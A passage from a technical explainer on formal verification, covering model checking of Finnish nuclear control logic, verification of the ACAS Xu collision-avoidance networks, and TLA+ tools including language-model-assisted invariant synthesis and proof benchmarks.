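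In their 2020 study, Buzhinsky and Pakonen gave each computer and connection a real-valued clock, as in a timed automaton, and kept the measurements as integers. Uppaal couldn't handle the model, so they used nuXmv. One requirement is that if the pressure stays above 70 bar in all four divisions for 150 milliseconds, the voting computer orders the control rods down within 300 milliseconds, unless someone resets it by hand. The 300 milliseconds are the sum of the longest delays along the way: 50 for the sensor's wire, 50 for the first computer, 150 for the network and 50 for the voting computer.

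They allowed an hour for each of 48 properties and tried two algorithms. Bounded model checking could only find violations. IC3, which builds an inductive invariant piece by piece, could also prove a property. Assuming no hardware failure, the results were:

| | Properties without time limits | Properties with time limits |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 20 | 28 |
| Proved by IC3 | 9 | 0 |
| Violations found by IC3 | 3 | 1 |
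| Violations found by bounded model checking | 9 | 18 |

The violations are not faults in a real plant, because Buzhinsky and Pakonen invented some details of the system and often wrote the same requirement in several versions, some stricter than others. They describe the 300-millisecond requirement as satisfied, but in their results nuXmv didn't prove any property with a time limit. For properties without time limits, they saw no verdict change when they moved from counted cycles to real time, so the simpler model of time was adequate for the properties they could compare.

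They also repeated every check with one division broken. VTT models the failure by letting that division's signals take arbitrary values, with the fault bit on or off. The divisions are identical, so breaking one covers the others. In an earlier test on industrial models, Pakonen and colleagues found that this adds little time in NuSMV, at most 16.3 seconds. For analog signals, however, the analyst again has to choose which values a broken sensor can output.

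### VTT's practice in 2025 and 2026

Pakonen's doctoral thesis, *Practical solutions for the model-checking of fault-tolerant instrumentation and control system logics* (2025), reports that VTT has found over a hundred design issues in nuclear and rail projects. According to the thesis, VTT's projects now use the new techniques it explores, including real-number models and verification by component. These techniques have already uncovered faults in logic that analysts had thought too complex to check.

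NuSMV remains important in industrial work. Every fault in Pakonen's collection, last updated in May 2026, was found with NuSMV. One reason may be nuXmv's licence, which allows only non-commercial or academic use. Buzhinsky and Pakonen noted in 2020 that this ruled out their method for commercial projects. VTT presumably needs a separate agreement, or another tool, to use real-number models in paid work.

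As at Rockwell Collins, verification by component gives each part a contract of assumptions and guarantees. *Compositional verification of nuclear safety I&C systems with OCRA* (Pakonen, 2024) applies this method to three older systems at Olkiluoto, using nuXmv together with OCRA, which checks these contracts. Pakonen's publication list also includes a 2025 paper on formal safety assessment in the renewal of the control systems at Olkiluoto 1 and 2.

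A component study can also help analysts decide what to check in a larger model. In one case study, a fault led an analyst to suspect that a CLOSE command might switch on and off repeatedly. The analyst wrote a property to rule this out and checked it in a NuSMV model with 152 blocks and 2.6 × 10⁶¹ reachable states. Bounded model checking showed that the property fails when the operator keeps ordering the system to close after it has reached its lower limit, because the logic then oscillates between two states. The designers had used the same pattern in several functions of the system.

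## The ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks

Rockwell Collins and VTT checked logic that people had drawn as diagrams, but a neural network contains no such logic. Training adjusts thousands of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs match a set of examples, and nobody can tell from the weights how the network will respond to other inputs. One of the most popular test cases for verifying such networks is a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that steers unmanned aircraft away from other traffic. An SMT-based tool proved that many of the prototype's individual outputs are acceptable, but a later search found encounters in which the same networks guide an aircraft into a near collision.

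### From a table to 45 networks

The developers of ACAS Xu precomputed the best advice for a large grid of encounters and stored it in a table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) puts the table's size at over 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. The prototype consists of 45 networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total.

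Once a second, the system gives advice to its own aircraft, the ownship, about another aircraft, the intruder. Five measurements go into a network:

- the distance between the aircraft
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's
- the speed of the ownship
- the speed of the intruder

Two more values determine which of the 45 networks runs: the previous advisory, with five possibilities, and the time until the aircraft are at the same altitude, with nine. The network scores five advisories, which are clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

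Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers. A unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit function, ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). This function leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

Developers had tested an earlier design in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the networks accept any real-valued distance, angle and speed, so simulations leave some inputs untested, as the six sampled risk scores did in the spending rule.

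### How Reluplex works

A solver needs the network as a formula. The weighted sums are linear equations, which the simplex algorithm can handle. The ReLUs are harder because each has two cases. If its input *z* is positive, the unit is active and its output is *z*. If *z* is negative, the unit is inactive and its output is 0. Once every unit's case is fixed, the whole network is linear. A solver could try every combination of cases, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

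Reluplex postpones these choices. It gives every unit two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and lets them disagree for a while. Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with one input *x* and two hidden units. The units' inputs are *p* = *x* and *q* = −*x*, their outputs are *P* = max(0, *p*) and *Q* = max(0, *q*), and the network's output is *y* = *P* + *Q*, the absolute value of *x*. Can *y* lie between 0.5 and 1 if *x* lies between 0 and 1? The search starts with every variable at zero and repairs one violation at a time:

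| Change | *x* | *p* | *P* | *q* | *Q* | *y* | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | *y* is below 0.5 |
| raise *y* and *P* | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | *P* differs from max(0, *p*) |
| raise *p* | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | *p* differs from *x* |
| raise *x* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | *q* differs from −*x* |
| lower *q* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

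The search returns "sat" with *x* = 0.5 without choosing a case for either unit. Most of the repairs are ordinary simplex steps. Simplex keeps a table of equations that express some variables in terms of the others. Before adjusting a variable that has its own equation, it pivots, which means it solves that equation for a different variable.

Repairs alone may never finish. Suppose that *x* lies between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that *y* ≤ 1. The solver looks for a case with *y* > 1. If *P* supplies all of *y*, then *x* must be greater than 1. If *P* and *Q* each supply a part, then *x* must be positive and negative at once. Each repair therefore breaks something else. After five repairs of the same unit, a limit that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment, Reluplex splits the problem into that unit's two cases:

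1. If *p* ≥ 0, then *x* ≥ 0, so *q* ≤ 0 and *Q* = 0. This gives *y* = *P* = *x*, which is at most 1.
2. If *p* ≤ 0, then *P* = 0 and *y* = *Q* = −*x*, which is also at most 1.

Both cases contradict *y* > 1, so the answer is "unsat" and the claim holds for every real *x* in the range. The second unit needed no split, because the sign of *p* determines the sign of *q*. Similarly, in the larger aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues often found that after Reluplex had split on about 10% of the units, the resulting limits settled all the others.

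General-purpose tools did much worse than Reluplex. The team gave eight simple queries about two of the networks to four SMT solvers and the optimizer Gurobi, with a four-hour limit per query. CVC4 and Z3 solved none of them, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

### What Katz and colleagues proved

The team then tested ten properties, each for a stated range of inputs. The times in the table are totals over the networks on which Reluplex finished.

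| Situation | Required answer | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder | clear of conflict scores at most 1,500 | proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| Distant, much slower intruder | clear of conflict is not the worst option | proved for 1 network, violated in 35 | 23 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching | a turn | proved for 42 networks | 7.8 |
| Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly | a turn | proved for 42 networks | 3.5 |
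| Intruder near, approaching from the left | strong right | proved for 1 network | 5.4 |
| Intruder at least 12,000 feet away, on nearly the opposite heading | clear of conflict | proved for 1 network | 50 |
| Large vertical separation | no strong turn | no answer | not given |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | clear of conflict or weak left | violated in 1 network | 11 |
| Intruder near, previous advice weak right | strong left | proved for 1 network | 28 |
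| Intruder at least 36,000 feet away, on nearly the opposite heading | clear of conflict | proved for 1 network | 5.5 |

Katz and colleagues accepted the 35 violations of the second property, because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice. The violation after "weak left" was a real mistake, because the network's output differed from the table it was supposed to imitate. The developers planned to retrain that network.

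Those running times date from 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition that shows the current state of the field and still includes the ACAS Xu networks among its benchmarks. The time limits for all queries in one benchmark can total at most six hours, whereas Reluplex spent 110 hours on its first property alone. Ten of the thirteen ranked tools ran on machines with graphics processors.

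The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes bounds on every unit's value over the whole input range. If those bounds are too loose to settle the claim, it splits the problem into cases. Reluplex also derived such bounds, but used them to help the simplex algorithm. Researchers still build on Reluplex, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends it to convolutional networks, which are often used for images.

### From single answers to whole encounters

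Let *s* describe an encounter at one moment, including the previous advice. Write *N*(*s*) for the networks' advice and *f*(*s*, *a*) for the encounter one second after advice *a*. Reluplex proves that *N*(*s*) is acceptable for every *s* in some range. Safety in flight is a claim about a sequence:

*s*₁ = *f*(*s*₀, *N*(*s*₀)), *s*₂ = *f*(*s*₁, *N*(*s*₁)), and so on

None of these states must be a near collision, which the ACAS Xu studies define as the aircraft being at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. The advice changes the next input, which makes the system a closed loop. Checking a single step therefore can't rule out a near collision, just as it wasn't enough for the approved payment that the agent later amended.

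Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, regard properties like the ten above as sanity checks. To prove more, they combined a network verifier with a model of the aircraft's movement. They used two simplified systems of their own, HorizontalCAS for turns and VerticalCAS for climbs and descents. The method has four steps:

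1. Divide the possible encounters into small cells.
2. For each cell, use the verifier to find every advisory that the network gives somewhere in the cell.
3. Start with the cells at the edge of the sensors' range. Work out where the aircraft could be a second later under any advisory from step 2, and mark every cell that this region touches.
4. Repeat step 3 from the marked cells until a near collision appears or the set stops changing.

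This abstraction is sound for safety because every real encounter has a counterpart among the marked cells. For HorizontalCAS, the set of marked cells stopped changing 115 seconds after the aircraft reached the same altitude. From then on, the set is an inductive invariant, so the proof covers all later times.

HorizontalCAS needed 74.1 million cells. With 40 networks and five advisories, that meant 14.8 billion queries, which took 227 processor-hours. The result guarantees a separation of 1,046 feet, but under narrow assumptions. The ownship always flies at 200 feet per second and turns at exactly the advised rate, and the intruder always flies in a straight line at 185 feet per second.

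The proof failed under each of three small changes: when the turn rates could vary slightly, when both aircraft had the same speed, and when the position measurements could be wrong by 5%. Julian and Kochenderfer had to train new networks, which give more alerts, to tolerate a turn-rate variation of 0.2 degrees per second. These failures don't show that a collision can happen, because the abstraction can raise false alarms.

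VerticalCAS was easier to analyse, requiring 653,600 cells and 5.5 processor-hours. Its proof still held when the ownship's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared. A three-second delay in the pilot's response was a bigger problem. The system might advise a descent while the pilot was still following an earlier instruction to climb. Once the aircraft had climbed past the intruder, the advice would reverse, and the cycle could repeat. Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule outside the network that forbids a second reversal, and the proof then succeeded.

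Such proofs have to restrict the pilot's behaviour because they count a collision as possible however unlikely it is. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) instead uses a probabilistic model of the aircraft's movement and gives a probabilistic guarantee for networks based on VerticalCAS.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the original 45 networks over their full range of speeds. Their model assumes conditions that favour the system: the sensors are perfect, the ownship follows all advice immediately and exactly, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed.

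They first changed the system so that it rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. The network then receives only finitely many inputs, so running it once on each input shows exactly what it does. Unlike the spending rule, which also had to handle scores between the six tested, the network never receives a value between grid points.

The search then runs backwards from all the near collisions. For each possible advisory, it calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. It keeps only the positions in which the network gives that advisory, and repeats the calculation from there. If no positions remain for a near collision, no encounter can end in it. If the search gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete unsafe encounter.

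The first grid used steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which divided the near collisions into 1,267,200 groups. The search usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the encounters on the original system, without rounding, and these also ended in near collisions. They describe four in detail:

| Encounter | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Duration | Final distance |
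|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn as soon as the intruder is in range | 140 | 1,113 | 58 s | 309 ft |
| Intruder coming from behind | 114 | 1,100 | 61 s | 254 ft |
| Fast ownship, altitudes converging | 964 | 1,198 | 75 s | 498.5 ft |
| Slow intruder | 111 | 390 | 159 s | under 500 ft |

The second encounter is the most worrying. The ownship starts clear of the intruder's path, and if it flew straight, the two would pass more than 4,000 feet apart. After seven seconds the system advises a right turn. Over the next 54 seconds it turns the ownship by almost 90 degrees, back into the intruder's path.

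In the fourth encounter, the advice switches from weak left to strong right shortly before the near collision. At that moment, the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, and its measured direction jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but they are far apart as network inputs, and Bak and Tran think this jump is the likely cause of the switch.

Random simulation would have found some of these cases. An average of 17 in 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude were unsafe, mostly with a slow ownship and a fast intruder. With changing altitudes, the average was about one in 21 million. In 150 million such simulations, no unsafe encounter had an ownship faster than 343 feet per second, far below the 964 in the table.

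Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes, with positions rounded in steps of 250 feet and speeds in steps of 50 feet per second. It applies to an aircraft only if the aircraft's software also does the rounding. The proof also checks for near collisions only once a second, and two aircraft approaching each other at 2,000 feet per second can cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone between checks.

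The result doesn't contradict the earlier proof for HorizontalCAS. When Bak and Tran fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second, their rounded version of the prototype was safe too.

### Why the proved properties did not exclude these encounters

Part of the explanation is that the first three encounters in the table never enter any of the ten input ranges that Katz and colleagues tested. For example, the property about an intruder straight ahead applies only when the aircraft are between 1,500 and 1,800 feet apart, the ownship is flying at 980 feet per second or faster, and the intruder at 960 or faster.

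Even inside that range, the property holds in cases where a near collision is unavoidable. The aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship sideways by only about 20 feet. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, no advice from the network can prevent a near collision.

Wider ranges wouldn't be enough either. A network that alternates between strong left and strong right every second would satisfy "advise a turn" each time, yet the aircraft would fly almost straight ahead. In the first of Bak and Tran's encounters, the system turns the ownship as soon as it becomes active, and it's hard to call any single advisory wrong, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way from that distance. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range or an additional advisory not to turn.

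Checks of single answers can guarantee safe flight if they establish an inductive invariant *J* that contains no near collision. The solver must then prove that *f*(*s*, *N*(*s*)) is in *J* for every *s* in *J*. Each query still concerns one answer but also includes the movement of the aircraft.

*Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (2020) uses a related idea called safeability. An advisory is safeable if, after the aircraft has followed it, later advice can still prevent a collision. The paper builds this condition into the network, so that the network cannot produce an advisory that violates it, however it is trained.

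### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Unlike most SMT solvers, Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, because exact arithmetic would be too slow for millions of pivots. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error every 5,000 pivots and rebuilt the table of equations if it exceeded 10⁻⁶. They acknowledge that this increases confidence in the answer but doesn't guarantee that it is correct. The network on the aircraft also rounds its results, so even a correct proof over the real numbers may not hold for it.

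Rounding can change the advice. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits, and one advisory, a turn, has the score 1,000 + 0.6, while clear of conflict has the score 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4. The exact scores are 1,000.6 and 1,000.8, so the turn wins because its score is lower. The computer rounds the turn's score to 1,001. It adds the other score from left to right and rounds 1,000.4 to 1,000 after each addition, so clear of conflict wins instead. If it added the two small numbers first, it would round 1,000.8 to 1,001, and the scores would tie.

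The common 32-bit format keeps about seven digits and has the same problem with larger numbers. In that format, adding 16,777,216 + 1 + 1 from left to right gives 16,777,216. Similar rounding could put a learned risk score on the wrong side of the threshold in an agent's oversight rule if the score is close to it.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found such failures in image classifiers. They used a verifier meant to prove that no small change to an image alters its classification. They dimmed each image until it only just passed verification, then searched for a nearby image that was classified differently. They tried this on 64 images with each of five programs, which used the same network weights but did the arithmetic differently. They found one in 82 of the 320 cases, ranging from 8 to 32 of the 64 images depending on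 the program. Jia and Rinard looked for borderline images on purpose, so ordinary images would fail much less often, but an attacker can run the same search.

One remedy is to prove the claim with a margin. In the four-digit example, each addition causes an error of at most 0.5, and the two scores need three additions. If a proof showed that clear of conflict scores more than 1.5 above the turn, clear of conflict would also score higher on the computer. The margin has to be calculated this way. Jia and Rinard warn that an arbitrary margin guarantees nothing, partly because a network can magnify its scores and the errors in them.

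Formulas in SMT-LIB's floating-point theory would account for every rounding, but they are so much harder to solve that, according to Jia and Rinard, the SMT-based verifiers in use for neural networks all used inexact arithmetic. Rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up takes less computation and keeps the true value between them. Both approaches depend on how the program does its arithmetic, so switching to a faster way of multiplying matrices can invalidate the proof.

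The network can instead be changed so that all its values are multiples of a fixed step that is more than twice the largest possible error. Rounding to the nearest multiple then removes the error. Bak and Tran avoid part of the problem by running the network on every grid point, so the results already include its rounding. Their calculation of the aircraft's positions still involves rounding.

The 2026 competition had to change its rules for the same reason. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. A counterexample must now satisfy the input limits exactly, and the organizers run the network to check the output. If the output misses its limits by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against tools that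 claim a proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases may still come out differently on another machine.

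## From a bounded search to a general proof in TLA+

The ACAS Xu studies always involve two aircraft, so their results don't need to cover larger numbers. A locking protocol or a replicated database has to work for any number of computers, but a finite search checks only one number at a time. TLA+, which the computer scientist Leslie Lamport designed, is a language for describing such systems as state machines. Amazon, Intel and Microsoft have used it. A TLA+ specification consists of variables, a formula for the start states and a formula for the allowed steps. Three tools read the same language, so engineers can first search a small instance and then prove the result for every size.

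### What the three tools certify

Konnov, Kuppe and Merz (2022), in *Specification and Verification With the TLA+ Trifecta*, applied all three tools to the same problem, detecting when a distributed computation has finished. Each node (computer) is either active or inactive. Active nodes may send messages, and a message makes its receiver active. The computation has finished when every node is inactive and no message is waiting. The safety property is that the system never reports the end too early.

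TLC, the explicit-state checker, needs a fixed number of nodes and, in this case, a limit on waiting messages, because otherwise there are infinitely many states. With at most three waiting messages, a node has 2 × 4 = 8 possible conditions, so four nodes have 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations. TLC found 4,097 reachable states, one more than this, because the finished state occurs both before and after the system reports it. With six nodes, it found 262,145.

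Apalache translates the specification into formulas for the SMT solver Z3. Its first mode is bounded model checking, which covers runs of up to *k* steps. With four nodes and ten steps this took less than a minute, but it slows considerably as either number grows. Its second mode checks whether a proposed invariant is inductive, which involves only a single step and took about a second for four nodes and 20 seconds for 100. TLC could never list the states of 100 nodes, since there are about 8¹⁰⁰ even with the message limit. Apalache doesn't need the message limit, but the specification's parameters must still be fixed and finite, as Informal Systems' *Getting Started* explains.

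TLAPS, the TLA+ Proof System, checks a proof that a person or an AI model has written. It divides the proof into small claims, called obligations, and passes each to an automatic prover. SMT solvers do most of the proving, and TLAPS tries them first by default, according to LORIA's *Supplementary material on the design of TLAPS*.

| Method | Number of nodes | Length of runs | What the user supplies |
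|---|---|---|---|
| TLC | fixed | any | limits that make the model finite |
| Apalache, bounded search | fixed | up to *k* steps | the number *k* |
| Apalache, induction check | fixed | any | an inductive invariant |
| TLAPS | any | any | an inductive invariant and a proof |

The table covers safety properties. TLC can also check liveness, but limiting a variable's range may hide an infinite run in which the variable exceeds that limit. TLA+'s *Apalache Symbolic Model Checker* calls Apalache's liveness checking experimental. TLAPS can prove liveness properties, but this usually takes more work than proving an invariant.

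### A token passed between processes

A small constructed example shows how the tools work together. Several processes share a resource, and only the process that holds a token may use it. Three sets describe the state: *holds* contains the processes that have the token, *moving* those to which it is on its way, and *using* those that are using the resource. At the start process 1 has the token and the other two sets are empty. There are four kinds of step:

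- **Enter.** A process that holds the token starts using the resource.
- **Leave.** A process stops using the resource.
- **Send.** A process that holds the token and isn't using the resource sends the token to some process.
- **Receive.** The token arrives.

In TLA+, a prime marks a variable's value after the step, so Send looks like this:

```
Send(i, j) ==
  /\ i \in holds
  /\ i \notin using
  /\ holds'  = holds \ {i}
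  /\ moving' = moving \cup {j}
  /\ using'  = using
```

The safety property is that at most one process uses the resource. For three processes, TLC finds nine reachable states and no violation. A proof for any number of processes needs an inductive invariant, and the engineer first tries "exactly one process holds the token". TLC refutes this after one step, because no process holds the token while it is moving. The engineer changes "exactly one" to "at most one", and TLC finds no violation.

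The candidate must also pass Apalache's induction check, which isn't limited to the nine reachable states. There are 512 ways to choose three sets of processes from three, so 503 states are unreachable. The engineer now works through the counterexamples to induction:

1. The candidate consists of the safety property and "at most one process holds the token". Apalache returns a state in which process 1 is using the resource and process 2 holds the token. Process 2 enters, and both use the resource. The engineer adds the condition that every process using the resource holds the token.
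2. Apalache returns a state in which process 1 holds a token and another token is on its way to process 2. When it arrives, two processes hold a token. The engineer adds that there is never a held token and a moving token at the same time.
3. Apalache returns a state in which nobody holds a token but two are moving. After one arrives, one process holds a token while the other is still moving. The engineer adds that at most one token is moving.

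The next check succeeds. The invariant is now:

```
Inv ==
  /\ using \subseteq holds
  /\ \A i, j \in holds  : i = j
  /\ \A i, j \in moving : i = j
  /\ holds = {} \/ moving = {}
```

It implies the safety property, because *using* lies inside a set with at most one member. Apalache has proved it only for three processes, but the argument for any number is short. Enter adds a process that already holds the token, and Leave only removes one. Before a Send, *holds* has exactly one member, so *moving* is empty. That one member isn't using the resource, so nobody is. Afterwards *holds* is empty and *moving* has one member. Before a Receive, *holds* and therefore *using* are empty, and afterwards the receiver is the only holder. The number of processes doesn't appear anywhere in this argument. In TLAPS, its outline is:

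```
THEOREM Spec => []Inv
<1>1. Init => Inv
<1>2. Inv /\ [Next]_vars => Inv'
<1>3. QED BY <1>1, <1>2, PTL DEF Spec
```

The symbol `[]` means "always", and `PTL` calls a prover for temporal logic. Steps 1 and 2 still need their own proofs, with one case for each kind of step.

TLC can also look for counterexamples to induction by picking random states that satisfy the candidate. *Formal Verification of a Distributed Dynamic Reconfiguration Protocol* (2021) used this method while proving a protocol related to the one in MongoDB. A random search may miss a counterexample that a solver would find, so it can refute a candidate but not prove it inductive.

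### Faults that appear only above the bound

Many engineers stop after the TLC search. They rely on the small-scope hypothesis, the assumption that any fault in a design will appear in some small instance. Konnov and colleagues broadly share this view from experience, but also give a counterexample.

It concerns Safra's algorithm, which solves the termination problem above. Each node counts the messages it has sent minus those it has received. A token travels from node 0 to the highest-numbered node and then down again, adding up the counts. It moves on only when the node holding it is inactive. A node turns black when it receives a message. When a black node passes on the token, the token turns black and the node turns white. Node 0 reports termination only if it is white and inactive, it has no message waiting, the token it receives is white, and the counts add up to zero. Otherwise it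 starts another round.

Konnov and colleagues introduced an error in which the token takes the colour of the node that passes it on, even if the token was already black. TLC finds a violation with four or more nodes, but the faulty version is correct with up to three. The following run shows why. The round starts with all nodes white, all counts at zero and only node 2 active.

| Event | Token's total | Token's colour |
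|---|---|---|
| Node 3 passes the token | 0 | white |
| Node 2 sends a message to node 3, which becomes active | 0 | white |
| Node 3 sends a message back, and node 2 turns black | 0 | white |
| Node 2 becomes inactive and passes the token | 0 | black |
| Node 1 passes the token | 0 | white, but should stay black |

Node 0 now reports termination while node 3 is still active. Losing the colour of the first node in a round does no harm, because the token hasn't yet collected a count that could be out of date. The last node before node 0 has no node after it to erase its colour. The error therefore matters only if there is a node between these two, which requires at least four nodes.

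TLC searched all 1.3 million states of the correct algorithm with three nodes in 42 seconds. With four nodes, it took about 50 minutes to cover 219 million states, and Konnov and colleagues call an exhaustive search with six nodes hopeless. Random runs are a faster way to look for errors in larger systems. With seven nodes and runs of up to 100 steps, TLC usually found each of six deliberate errors within two or three seconds.

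*TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar miss in a specification of MongoDB's transactions. The specification wrongly allowed one transaction to use two routers that read the data as of different times. Model checking couldn't find this fault because it had used a configuration with one router. An AI agent found it later.

No fixed bound is safe for every design. Suppose a lock hands out tickets numbered from 0 to 255 and then starts again at 0. Two waiting processes can have the same ticket only if at least 257 are waiting.

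A general proof removes the bound. Edsger Dijkstra had already published an inductive invariant for Safra's algorithm, and proving it inductive in TLAPS took one person-day and about 230 lines. The proof has a gap because Konnov and colleagues stated some elementary facts about sums without proving them.

### Real-valued variables

TLA+ has a standard module for real numbers, but the tools support them poorly. TLC rejects a step that lets a variable take any value from an infinite set. The user can replace the set of reals with a finite list for the search, as Akarlar did with price changes.

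Apalache's manual, by Informal Systems, describes arithmetic on integers and natural numbers, and both become integers in the solver. A user can scale fractions to integers, for example by writing a risk score in thousandths. Apalache would then find the gap at 0.5 in the spending rule, which becomes 500, but would miss a fault that occurs only between 0.500 and 0.501. Scaling also works in TLC, but ProB's *TLA* notes that TLC's integers have 32 bits, so an amount in cents can't go much above $21 million.

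For TLAPS, a user pointed out in 2014 that Z3 can handle real numbers and asked whether TLAPS would. Lamport replied on the TLA+ forum that no industrial user had asked for this and that there were no plans to add it. Ten years later, Gunasekera, Sogokon and colleagues (2024), in *Real Arithmetic in TLAPM*, modified the proof manager so that it sends claims about polynomials over the reals to Z3. One of their examples has two real variables that change as follows:

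*x*′ = 2*x*/3 + *y*/2, *y*′ = *x*/2 − *y*/3

At the start *x*² + *y*² ≤ 1, and the claim is that *x* always stays between −1 and 1. The claim isn't inductive on its own, because *x* = 1 and *y* = 1 lead to *x*′ = 7/6. The condition *x*² + *y*² ≤ 1 is inductive. Squaring and adding the two equations gives

(*x*′)² + (*y*′)² = (25*x*² + 12*xy* + 13*y*²)/36

Since 2*xy* is at most *x*² + *y*², the right-hand side is at most (31*x*² + 19*y*²)/36, which is at most *x*² + *y*². The modified TLAPS can leave this calculation to Z3, and the result holds for all real starting values and any number of steps. The modified TLAPS doesn't support functions such as sine or the logarithm. Without the modification, a user can still check an inequality like this one directly in an SMT solver, but must check by hand that it matches the specification.

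### IC3Syn and the search for invariants

In the token example three counterexamples were enough to find the invariant. For real protocols the search can take experts weeks or months, according to Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*. Their tool, IC3Syn, combines TLC and Apalache with a language model. It follows IC3, the algorithm that the Finnish nuclear study used, which keeps a sequence of conditions called frames. Frame *i* is true in every state that the system can reach in at most *i* steps. The main loop works like this:

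1. Apalache looks for a state in the last frame from which one step violates the safety property.
2. Apalache then looks for a predecessor of that state in the frame before, and continues backwards. If it gets back to a start state, the fault is real.
3. If a bad state has no predecessor, the language model proposes 10 to 15 conditions that would exclude it. TLC discards those that fail in some reachable state.
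4. Apalache checks that a remaining condition holds at the start and after any step from the previous frame. If so, the tool adds it to the frames.
5. When no bad state is left, the tool adds a new frame and carries over the conditions that still hold one step later. Once two neighbouring frames are equal, they form an inductive invariant.

If the model never produces anything useful, the tool can exclude the bad states one by one. This eventually works in a finite instance, but it may take too long in practice.

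Cao and colleagues compared this with asking the model, Claude Opus 4.6, for a whole invariant at once. In one test, on a protocol in which several nodes vote on whether to commit a transaction, the model made 44 attempts in ten minutes and failed. It often included the false claim that the coordinator orders an abort only if some node hasn't voted yes, when a node can vote yes and then crash. Each attempt had 13 to 26 conditions, and the counterexample didn't show which one was wrong. IC3Syn solved the same protocol in 171 seconds with two calls to the model, because each call concerned a few particular bad states.

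IC3Syn found invariants for all 29 protocols, while the model alone found them for 23. With a weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash, IC3Syn solved 27. IC3PO, an older tool without a language model, solved 26 and was often much faster, so IC3Syn's advantage is limited to a few hard cases. IC3Syn took 4,525 seconds on the hardest, a MongoDB protocol for changing which servers belong to a group, and a single induction check could take more than 400 seconds. Most of the 29 protocols come from a public collection, so the model may have seen some of the invariants during training.

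The search covers only finite instances, so Cao and colleagues proved all 29 invariants in TLAPS for any number of participants. AI agents wrote most of these proofs, including one of over 3,000 lines for the MongoDB protocol.

### How much of the proof AI can write

Even with the right invariant, a solver may fail on an obligation that is too large. In *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation*, Zhou and Tripakis (2025) use a language model only to split claims into smaller ones, which TLAPS then checks. For example, to prove that *x* = 26 when *x* and *y* are whole numbers with 0 < *y* < *x* and *x* + *y* + *xy* = 80, the system first proves that (*x* + 1)(*y* + 1) = 81. The only suitable factors are 27 and 3, so *x* = 26.

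TLAPS-Bench tests the whole task. An agent receives a specification and a property and must find the invariants and write the proof itself. It may use TLC and Apalache along the way, but only a proof that TLAPS accepts counts, or a counterexample if the property is false. The benchmark has 265 properties from 95 specifications. Cheng and colleagues tested four OpenAI models on 70 properties from 12 specifications, with three attempts each. At the highest reasoning effort, the results were:

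| Model | Properties proved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31 of 70 | $329 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 of 70 | $1,086 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 15 of 70 | $5,602 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7 of 70 | $31 |

These figures probably understate what the models can do on an average specification, because Cheng and colleagues moved most of the easier properties out of the test set. But 15 of Sol's 31 successes come from one protocol, which keeps copies of data in a multiprocessor's memory consistent. Sol proved none of the 18 properties of ZooKeeper, a widely used coordination service.

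For etcd, another such service, Sol proved that two servers never lead in the same term. The invariant is that each leader has votes from a majority and each server votes only once per term. Any two majorities share a server, so two leaders in one term would both need that server's only vote. This argument works for any number of servers. But Sol couldn't prove that etcd never loses a committed entry.

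Most failed attempts left the proof incomplete, often because the agent hadn't found a strong enough invariant. In 537 attempts, the agent gave the automatic provers a whole property without splitting it up. A good abstraction can matter more than effort. Terra wrote about 13,000 lines on two ZooKeeper leadership properties and proved neither, while Astra proved both by treating recorded votes and acknowledgements still in transit alike, as support for a leader.

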